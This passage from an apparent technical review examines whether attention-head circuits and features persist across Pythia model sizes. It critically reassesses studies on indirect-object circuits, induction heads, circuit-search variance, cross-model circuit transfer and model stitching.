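Eight billion tokens is less than 3% of Pythia's training. Tigges and colleagues see the shared timing as support for the quantization model, since all sizes trained on the same text, where common skills would come up equally often for each. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already found roughly the same timing for induction heads in other transformers of up to 13 billion parameters.

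### Scores for each step of the algorithm

Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to test whether the heads work together as the indirect-object algorithm requires, one step at a time. For the heads $K$ that should influence a set of receivers $R$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in K} |\Delta_{h \to R}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |\Delta_{h \to R}|},$$

where $\Delta_{h \to R}$ is the change in the logit difference when head $h$ affects $R$ with its corrupted output. If all heads together have an effect of 3.0 on the final scores, and name movers and copy suppression heads account for 2.1 of it, the score is 70%.

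| Receivers | Heads that should influence them | Score in models from 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Generally above 50% |

After the circuit formed, the scores stayed fairly level for the rest of training. In Trott's terms, the circuit has functional, developmental and relational correspondence across models whose non-embedding parameter counts span a thirtyfold range.

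The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Name movers had to pass a separate test of whether they copy names, and S-inhibition heads had to shift the name movers' attention from John to Mary, as the algorithm requires. At the third step, a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average and a manual check of its attention supported this. Many heads can be above average, and the paper gives no score for random sets of the same size, so it is unclear how far the third score exceeds chance. A score just above 50% also means that nearly half of the influence comes from heads of unknown type.

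Two of the smaller models are exceptions. Pythia-70M doesn't learn the task, so it has no circuit to compare. In Pythia-160M's circuit, induction heads detect the second "John" without the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression lowers the score of the correct name in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia it mostly lowers the score of the repeated, incorrect name, which helps the model choose the correct one.

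### Individual heads and circuit size

The heads that fill these roles change even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost that behaviour while a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a lost one, may be involved. Circuits in larger models generally changed less, although the pronoun circuit could still shift late in training.

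The number of components in a circuit tends to grow with model size. The correlation between the two was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the one for greater-than does. Pythia-2.8B has 1,056 heads and MLP layers, compared with 54 in Pythia-70M, so a circuit can gain components while taking up a smaller share of the model. Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that larger models spread each role over more heads instead of making each head more specialised.

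### Name movers that Pythia-1B can do without

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a later study, complicates the findings at one of these sizes, Pythia-1B. Xu looked for name movers by attention alone, choosing the five heads whose attention most favoured the correct name over the repeated one. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages over all prompts, which removes whatever they contribute to a particular sentence. Before this replacement, accuracy was 90.4%.

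| Heads removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Same number of random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five with name-mover attention | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| Five with S-inhibition attention | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |

Removing the apparent name movers helped slightly, if at all. But removing both groups together cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. Removing heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy by 82 points. Xu concludes that early layers have largely computed the answer before the name-mover pattern appears, and that the later layers contain a partly redundant route.

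This is good evidence that finding a familiar attention pattern in a larger model doesn't show that the model contains a familiar circuit. It is weaker evidence against the conclusions of Tigges and colleagues, who also required name movers to copy names and to lower the logit difference when patched. Previous-token heads supply induction heads with their input, so the 82-point drop is compatible with the third step of the algorithm. Path patching Xu's five heads would show whether they have a direct effect that other heads replace when the five are removed.

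Xu ran the same tests on OLMo and OLMoE, two models trained on different text. Removing S-inhibition heads did the most damage in OLMo, while removing name movers did the most in OLMoE. The consistency across Pythia sizes may therefore be partly due to their shared data and architecture.

### Successor heads and a test through the vocabulary

Successor heads have a longer record of turning up in different models. Gould and colleagues described them in 2023, and Xu lists GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M among the models where they found them. Tigges and colleagues reimplemented Gould and colleagues' test, which uses only the weights. It multiplies matrices to form

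$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $\text{MLP}_0$ the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and $W_U$ the unembedding. Each entry of $M$ is the head's contribution to one token's logit when it attends to another. The head's score is the share of numbers, days and months for which this contribution is larger for the correct next item than for any other item in the test.

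Scores computed from $M$ can be compared across model sizes, even though the models' residual streams have no matching coordinates, because $M$ maps tokens to tokens and all Pythia models share a vocabulary. But a score shows only what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether the model uses that output. In the Pythia circuits, successor scores eventually fell during training, while greater-than performance did not.

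### How many heads it takes to break a task

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measures how concentrated circuits are by removing attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counting how many removals it takes to destroy 80% of performance. The comparison covers Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The factual prompts are incomplete sentences such as "The capital of France is".

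| Task | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | More than 20 | 22 | 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts known at all three sizes | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts concentration better than size does. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the matrices that determine what they can attend to and copy. One removal therefore disables six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia, so part of the contrast comes from counting removals rather than heads. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data. For facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives eight removals in the text but one in the table.

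Within Pythia, the result for facts depends on which facts are tested. On the 84 facts that Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B all recall, the number of heads goes from 135 to 50 to 93 as size increases, with no steady trend. When each model is tested on all the facts it recalls (91, 265 and 357 of the 493, respectively), the number falls from 135 to 36 to 4. This decline doesn't show that larger models store facts in fewer heads, because the difficulty of the facts changes along with model size.

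The most important head in Pythia-6.9B also differs between the two sets. It is in layer 4 for the model's own facts and in layer 16 for the shared ones. However, two of the results seem to contradict each other. Venkatesh reports that removing layer 16's heads destroys all of Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on its own facts, but that removing the heads in any single layer never lowers its accuracy on the shared facts by more than 30%. The shared facts are a subset of the model's own, so it should have failed on them as well. Unless the two conditions measured damage differently, the contrast between 4 and 93 heads needs checking.

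Head counts also need to be compared with the total number of heads in each model. Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so 135 is nearly all of them, and the test has not really found a circuit. On the shared facts, the heads counted make up 94% of the total at 160M, 13% at 1.4B and 9% at 6.9B. For repeated tokens, the count rises from 22 to 28 heads, but the percentage falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. Whether a circuit spreads out with size can therefore depend on whether it is measured by the number of heads or by their percentage of the total.

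The indirect-object counts of 5, 2 and 3 need not conflict with the growing circuits that Tigges and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. Suppose a circuit has three steps in sequence, with four interchangeable heads at each. Keeping it fully intact takes all twelve heads, while breaking it takes only the four at one step. Adding heads to each step would raise both numbers, but adding steps would raise only the number needed to keep the circuit intact.

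The indirect-object counts are also fragile, because on Venkatesh's sentences the models give the right name only slightly more probability than the wrong one. Pythia-1.4B's average logit difference there is 0.41, or odds of about 1.5 to 1, so a drop of a third of a point counts as 80% damage. On Xu's prompts, the smaller Pythia-1B reaches 4.00, or about 55 to 1.

The most important head for the indirect-object task is in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. Venkatesh describes this as a shift to deeper layers. However, the models have 12, 24 and 32 layers respectively, so the head is two thirds of the way up the smallest model and halfway up the two larger ones. Neither its layer number nor its relative depth is preserved across all three sizes.

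### Whether Pythia-160M has working induction heads

Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has "no functional induction heads". This conflicts with the indirect-object circuit, which relies on induction heads at that size, and with other studies. The tests differ in what they repeat and what they measure:

| Study | Input | Measure | Result for Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | A random pair A B among other tokens, then A again | Loss on B | Worse than chance |
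| Venkatesh | The same | Attention at the position an induction head should use | 0.67 in one head in layer 8 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 random tokens, repeated in order | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence | Similar to other sizes |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Five words and a target, ten other words, then the five words again | Whether the target is the model's top choice | Correct at least 92.9% of the time |

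The third row comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which measured induction scores in seven Pythia models.

Venkatesh's attention result shows that Pythia-160M has a head that finds the right position, the first half of what an induction head does. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the whole model can copy when more of the sequence repeats. Five matching words are much stronger evidence of repetition than one matching token, and the words are ordinary lowercase words, not arbitrary tokens.

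Tests with a single repeated token are also hard for larger models. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Pythia-1B is only 4.05% accurate on a similar test with 256-token sequences. The paper nevertheless finds that a group of three to six induction heads is necessary for the task in every model tested, including Pythia-160M. On Venkatesh's test, Pythia-1.4B counts as successful with a loss 5.8 below chance. If chance means guessing evenly among 50,304 tokens, the model's typical probability for the correct token is still only about 0.7%.

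The different tests therefore explain most of the conflict, and Pythia-160M very probably has working induction heads. They don't explain why its loss was 7.7 worse than chance. A model that simply didn't detect the repetition could do much better by spreading probability across many tokens. Under the same assumption about chance, a loss that high means the correct token got a probability of about one in 100 million, so the model must have been confidently predicting something else. The decline that van der Wal and colleagues found late in Pythia-160M's training could contribute, but the model can still copy five-word sequences. Repeating one, two, three and five tokens from the same random vocabulary, at several checkpoints, would separate these explanations.

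### Heads that persist but matter less

A kind of head can also persist in larger models while a task depends on it less. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. They showed each model ten worked examples of a task and one new question, and replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages.

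In Pythia-70M, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy. In larger models, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size. Above 1B parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Induction scores were similar at all sizes, so checking only whether the larger models had induction heads would not have revealed this change.

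The importance of induction heads also depends on the measure. Earlier work attributed learning from context to induction heads because removing them reduced how much models benefit from more preceding text. Yin and Steinhardt reproduced that effect in models above 345M parameters, where induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure. Induction heads can therefore remain useful for predicting ordinary text while contributing little to answering questions from examples.

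Some heads also change roles. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all the Pythia models, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If circuits persist, a small model's circuit should help to find the larger model's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this in Llama-3, a model family from Meta, and in Qwen-2.5. They start with a list $s_S$ of how important each head and MLP layer is in the small model. A learned matrix $W$ turns it into a list for the large model, which then sets how much of each component's original activation to keep:

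$$m = \sigma(s_S W), \qquad \tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $W$ to keep as few of the large model's components as possible while keeping its predictions close to its normal ones. This training uses the large model's predictions but doesn't require finding its circuit first.

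The evaluation keeps different proportions of the highest-ranked components and averages how much performance remains. The table below shows the scores of the best transferred circuits on multiple-choice questions. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of the gap between a random mapping and a direct search is closed by transfer.

| Small to large model | Random mapping | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Gap closed |
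|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues divide the transferred score by the direct one, which gives 28% to 33% for Qwen-2.5. A random mapping reaches 22% to 25% on that measure, so very little transferred. The success from Llama-3 1B to 3B is also less impressive because the direct search used for comparison did poorly in the 3B model, scoring 0.28 on the indirect-object task, barely above the random score of 0.25.

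In a more encouraging control experiment on the 1B and 3B pair, shuffling the small model's importance scores made the transferred circuits worse on all six tasks, so the scores contain information about the larger model. Matching components by relative depth alone did no better than chance, which suggests that relative depth isn't enough to locate a component's counterpart in a larger Pythia model.

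### Comparing only what small models can do

A circuit comparison needs a task that every model can perform. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models, and nearly all their models ended up performing equally well. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes similar circuits more likely at every size, because a simple task may have only one or two practical solutions, so models of any size would find the same one. Tigges and colleagues think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

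They did look at learning curves on four harder benchmarks, including science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Beyond some size, larger models again learned no faster. But they traced no circuits for these benchmarks, so the curves can't show whether the models solved the questions the same way.

The comparison also covers only head types that researchers had already discovered in other models. Tigges and colleagues checked how much of each Pythia circuit these types explained, so a new kind of head that Pythia-2.8B had developed for the task would appear only as a somewhat lower score.

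Venkatesh's facts involve the same trade-off. The 84 shared facts allow a comparison on identical questions, but they make up less than a quarter of the 357 that Pythia-6.9B answers correctly. Using all 357 covers more of that model's abilities but confounds its size with the difficulty of the questions.

Leaving out the smallest model would get around part of this. Since there are only 493 facts in total, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B must recall at least 129 of the same ones, and Pythia-160M recalls only 84 of those. That leaves at least 45 facts that Pythia-160M doesn't recall, on which to compare the two larger models. The same approach would work for whole tasks. Researchers could find tasks that Pythia models first manage at 1B, trace the circuits there, and look for them in the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models.

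## Repeated circuit searches and the problem of many valid circuits

A model can contain several sets of connections that are each enough for a task, so two circuit searches on Pythia-160M would probably give different circuits. Finding different circuits in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B therefore doesn't show that the two models solve the task differently, though they might. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the variation between repeated searches in five Pythia sizes and tested whether it reflects any difference in computation.

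### Why overlap can mislead

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits that share no connections to 1 for identical circuits.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Suppose a model has two induction heads, X and Y, and needs only one of them for copying. A search that removes every unnecessary component will keep just one. If one run keeps the route from a previous-token head through X to the output, and another keeps the route through Y, the overlap is 0. Both circuits still copy in the same way.

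High overlap between two circuits doesn't establish that they share a mechanism either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals depending on the prompt's wording. Two circuits could therefore have the same heads and connections but carry different information.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. For networks trained on simple logical functions, they found several circuits that reproduced the output without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. Larger networks had more valid explanations. If Pythia behaves similarly, the circuits found by repeated searches will tend to overlap less in a larger model, even when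 the mechanism is the same.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The copying task, which Pythia-160M passed, uses sequences of random words. For example, the input could be "table river cloud paper stone lamp", followed by ten other words and then "table river cloud paper stone", and the model should predict "lamp". The corrupted version replaces the second "table river cloud paper stone" with five random words, so nothing repeats.

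Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words without changing the task. They grouped lowercase words into four bands of 703 by how often the words occur in the Pile, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, sampled from all four bands in proportion to word frequency. For each condition they generated three independent sets of sequences. They ran a separate circuit search on each set in each of five models from 70M to 1.4B, which gave 75 circuits.

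Their search method was ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the whole model and tests one connection at a time by giving it the value it has on the corrupted sequence. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Each removal affects later ones. For example, once the route through head X is removed, the route through Y becomes necessary.

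The table gives each model's average circuit size and overlap. The last column, calculated from the circuit sizes, shows the overlap expected between two random sets of connections.

| Model | Connections in the model | Connections in a circuit | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
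| 410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Word frequency affects which connections ACDC selects. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than circuits from different bands, but the difference in Jaccard index is at most 0.032. Repeating the search within one band changes the circuit much more. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share only about 56% of their connections (a Jaccard index of 0.385).

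The lower overlap in larger models fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that bigger networks have more valid circuits, but it could have other causes. Circuits in Pythia-70M contain nearly a third of the model's connections, so they overlap more by chance. ACDC also used fewer examples in larger models (256 in the two smallest and 64 in Pythia-1.4B), which makes its measurements noisier. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because on a second task, with 128 examples for every model, overlap within a band still fell from 0.91 at 70M to 0.59 at 1.4B.

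Other search methods have the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that any search for a sparse circuit has to estimate how important each connection is on individual inputs, combine the estimates over a limited dataset, and decide which connections to keep. A small change in score between runs can move a connection across the cut-off and change the circuit. The paper suggests that giving important connections more weight might reveal a stable core.

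### Running each circuit on other words

If a model used different mechanisms for rare and common words, a circuit found with rare words should work much better on rare words than on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on sequences from the other conditions while corrupting the values on every connection outside the circuit. On average, circuits were only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own condition.

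They also report a "transfer efficiency" for connections specific to one band, which is the accuracy gain on other bands as a percentage of the gain on the same band. They measured these gains by adding one band's specific connections to a universal core, the connections that ACDC selected in all five conditions. Transfer efficiency was 81% in Pythia-70M and 97% in Pythia-1.4B.

However, this test seems to have added more than the connections found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's 12.4% accuracy plus the 75.6-point gain equals the full circuit's 87.9%, apart from rounding, and the same is true of the other four models. The test therefore probably added every connection in the band's circuit outside the core, including some that other bands' circuits also contain. The result still shows that whole circuits work across bands, but it repeats the previous test instead of isolating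 what is unique to each band.

A better test of the unique connections is to leave them out. A majority core, containing only the connections ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Connections found in only one band are also unstable, and only 1–2% recur in all three draws. The circuits look specialised for certain words, but tests of what they do show no reliable difference, a pattern Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization.

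The majority core works much better than the universal core, which recovers only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Requiring a connection to appear in every condition is too strict when several connections can replace one another. If half the searches keep head X and half keep head Y, the universal core will include neither, and the copying route will be incomplete.

Some differences between bands remain in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two higher-frequency bands reach 71.7% accuracy on lower-frequency words, whereas the lower bands' own circuits average 82.9%. Transfer in the other direction is much better, at 92.1%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of what the smaller ones use. The model also settles on its final prediction later for rare words, about 90% of the way through the layers for the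 rarest band, compared with about 61% for the most common.

### Swapped activations and a second task

Interchange interventions test whether the model represents answers from different bands in the same form. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from one band and replaced its residual stream at the last position with that of a sequence from another band. In models with more than 70M parameters, this made the model predict the second sequence's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better than swaps between bands.

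This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because they made the swap at the layer where it worked best. In Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, that is the last layer. The residual stream after the last layer determines the prediction, so the swap has to succeed whenever the model gets the second sequence right. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two layers follow the swap, but the model has probably done most of the copying by then.

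A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gives stronger support. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is" despite the intervening singular noun. On the three bands matched for word length, circuits were at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. The majority core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. The low-frequency circuits weren't consistently larger in this task, and the imbalance in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This fits the idea that circuit size caused the imbalance in the copying task.

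Copying circuits scored at most 17% on the agreement task in Pythia-70M and at most 7% in the larger models. This suggests that good transfer between bands does not happen merely because almost any circuit works on almost any input.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their procedure can detect two mechanisms when a model has them. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads broke copying but not recall, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 58% when a circuit for one rule was tested on the other.

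This makes it unlikely that the procedure would miss two entirely separate mechanisms in Pythia. But attention heads and MLPs are easy to tell apart, and two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to detect. ACDC also makes one decision per connection for the whole sequence, so it can't distinguish circuits that use the same connection at different positions.

### Keeping connections or whole components

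The accuracy of a circuit depends on what the researcher leaves intact when testing it. For example, a model might have three heads, A, B and C. Head A sends its result to B and C, and all three heads send their results directly to the output, making five connections. A search selects two of them, A to B and B to the output.

In edge-level evaluation, only those two connections carry their normal values, and the other three carry corrupted ones. Source-level evaluation preserves every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Heads A and B both qualify, so the connections from A to C and from A to the output also carry normal values. Only the connection from C to the output is corrupted. If the direct connection from A to the output contributes most of the answer, the circuit passes the source-level test even though it doesn't include that connection.

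Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core in both ways:

| Model | Core, edge level | Core, source level | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| 160M | 62% | 95% | 96% |
| 410M | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| 1B | 42% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.4B | 12% | 97% | 98% |

The core seems to be a complete circuit at every size when evaluated at source level, but at edge level it accounts for less of the task as models grow from 160M to 1.4B. At 1.4B, the gap between the two scores reaches 85 percentage points. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation could conclude that a circuit persists when it lacks most of the connections it needs.

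The 85-point gap applies to the universal core, which is incomplete by design. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already reach 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their score by only about ten points before they matched the whole model.

The results also depend on the choice of corrupted values. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used averages over many corrupted sequences instead of values from a single sequence, the core's edge-level accuracy was 28–32% in the two smallest models and at most 0.5% in the three largest. By this measure, the core stops working between 160M and 410M parameters.

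### What EAP-IG's low scores mean for earlier results

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this method with ACDC on the copying task. In models above 70M parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of connections recovered 79–99%. This fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' objection that the connections EAP-IG selects may not join up.

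Tigges and colleagues let the size of each circuit vary so that it kept at least 80% of performance, so the 2–15% figure doesn't apply to their circuits. Their measures were also less demanding. The indirect-object score compares only two names, whereas in the copying task the correct word has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Much of their evidence for a shared algorithm came from path patching instead.

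The comparison raises a question about the finding that circuits tend to grow with model size. To recover half of the model's accuracy on the copying task, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as ACDC's circuits had in Pythia-70M, and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B. If EAP-IG also selects more surplus connections in larger models on other tasks, circuits could seem to grow while the mechanism stays the same size. Running ACDC on the indirect-object task at several model sizes would test this.

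The two papers also differ on how strict the earlier evaluation was. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it as source-level, but Tigges and colleagues report corrupting the connections outside the circuit, which is edge-level evaluation. The 85-point gap therefore can't be applied directly to Tigges and colleagues' faithfulness scores.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Changing a prompt's sentence template may affect the circuit found more than changing its words. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M for a separate circuit for each prompt, using several templates per task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits in Pythia-160M also depended on the template. Wu and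 colleagues conclude that a model doesn't have one circuit for a whole task.

This is compatible with the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the sentence pattern. A model could use one mechanism for all words in one template and another for a different template. But low overlap between templates is weak evidence of different mechanisms, for the same reason that low overlap between frequency bands is. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would be a more direct test. If a study of a small model uses one template and a study of a larger model uses another, a difference caused by wording could be mistaken for one caused by size.

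### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from models of five sizes, but transferred them only between conditions within the same model. Their evidence for a single mechanism therefore applies to each model separately.

They do report similarities in the kinds of heads involved. In all five models, previous-token heads were more common among heads in the universal core than among other heads. In every model above 70M, the same was true of heads that attend from the last position to the answer, as induction heads should. All 25 of these heads in Pythia-1.4B belong to the core. This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads contribute to copying at each size, but it doesn't show how much of the copying they account for.

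A transfer test between sizes could measure that. Since head numbers don't correspond between models, the researcher would have to describe the small model's circuit by the roles of its heads:

1. Run several searches in the small model with the same prompts, and keep the connections that most of them select.
2. Classify the heads in this majority circuit by role, and note which roles connect to which.
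3. Find heads with those roles in the larger model, using a test that doesn't depend on a circuit search.
4. Keep only the corresponding connections in the larger model, and measure accuracy at edge level.
5. Compare the result with the larger model's own majority circuit, with random sets of equally many connections, and with a circuit for another task.

If the transferred circuit did nearly as well as the larger model's own circuit and the comparison circuits failed, the mechanism would very probably have persisted. If the transferred circuit failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the roles might describe the small model's circuit too crudely. Repeating the test with different templates and different corrupted values would show whether the result depends on those choices.

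Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would be a good pair to start with. Both have 80,581 possible connections, so a difference in circuit size couldn't come from the number of connections available.

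## Features translated and matched between model sizes

The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so researchers can't directly use a feature's direction from one model in the other. Instead, they learn a map that translates one residual stream into the other, or they match features that fire on the same tokens.

### Stitching two residual streams

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, using the versions trained on the deduplicated Pile. A stitch is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained one stitch from the small model's activations $h_A$ up to the large model's width, and another from the large model's activations $h_B$ down:

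$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow.$$

Both models read the same text, and training minimises the following sum, where MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {}& \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A) \\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)), h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)), h_B).\end{aligned}$$

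The terms without $\alpha$ make each translated activation resemble the other model's activation on the same token. The terms with $\alpha$ push the two stitches toward being inverses of each other. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

The stitches were tested by running one model up to a middle layer, translating the result, and letting the other model finish the prediction. The table gives the loss on web text. The last column, calculated from the loss, is the probability that the model typically gives the correct token.

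| Route | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70M alone | 3.60 | 2.7% |
| 160M alone | 3.14 | 4.3% |
| Start in 70M, finish in 160M | 3.99 | 1.8% |
| Start in 160M, finish in 70M | 4.21 | 1.5% |
| 70M to 160M and back to 70M | 3.62 | 2.7% |
| 160M to 70M and back to 160M | 3.29 | 3.7% |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and conclude that models of different sizes share features. The losses are far below the 10.8 that guessing evenly among 50,304 tokens would give. But both combined models predict worse than Pythia-70M alone, so the translation loses something the later layers use.

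The almost perfect round trip from 70M is weak evidence of similarity, because a vector of 512 numbers fits into 768 and a second map could exactly undo even a random map between those sizes. The round trip from 160M is more informative because it compresses 768 numbers to 512 in the middle step. The loss rises by only 0.15, which means that most of what the later layers use fits into 512 dimensions. An ordinary compression method might do as well, but Chen and colleagues don't compare the stitch with one.

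The upward stitch has nearly 400,000 trainable parameters, but the stitches trained on about 90 million tokens and the losses come from new text, so overfitting isn't the main concern. The bigger problem is that both models read the same tokens. Part of the residual stream at a middle layer still reflects the current token's embedding, so a map that translated only the token's identity would already bring the two streams closer. A suitable control would replace each activation with the receiving model's average activation for that token. The real stitch's improvement over this control would then be the evidence for shared features.

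The choice of layers also makes agreement more likely. Chen and colleagues fixed layer 3 in Pythia-70M and picked the layer of Pythia-160M whose activations correlated best with it, which was layer 4. This is a reasonable way to look for a counterpart anywhere in the larger model, but it means the table shows something close to the best case. The two layers are also at different relative depths, halfway up the small model and a third of the way up the large one.

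### Carrying a sparse autoencoder to a wider model

A stitch can translate a whole SAE. The SAEs here have separate weights for detecting features and for writing them back:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)W_d + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_e$ is the direction that detects one feature, each row of $W_d$ is the direction that represents it, and $\sigma$ keeps only a few features active. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, Chen and colleagues map an activation down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. All the maps are affine, so the three steps combine into a new SAE with the weights

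$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

The new SAE has the same features in the same order, but each direction now has 768 coordinates.

Every activation passes through a 512-dimensional space, so the matrices $W_e'$ and $W_d'$ have a rank of at most 512. Even with tens of thousands of features, the carried SAE can detect and reconstruct variation along at most 512 independent directions, two thirds of the larger model's 768. Between Pythia-14M and Pythia-1.4B, it could cover only 128 of 2,048, or 6%. A carried SAE can therefore show whether a small model's features persist, but it will miss anything the larger model represents only in the other directions.

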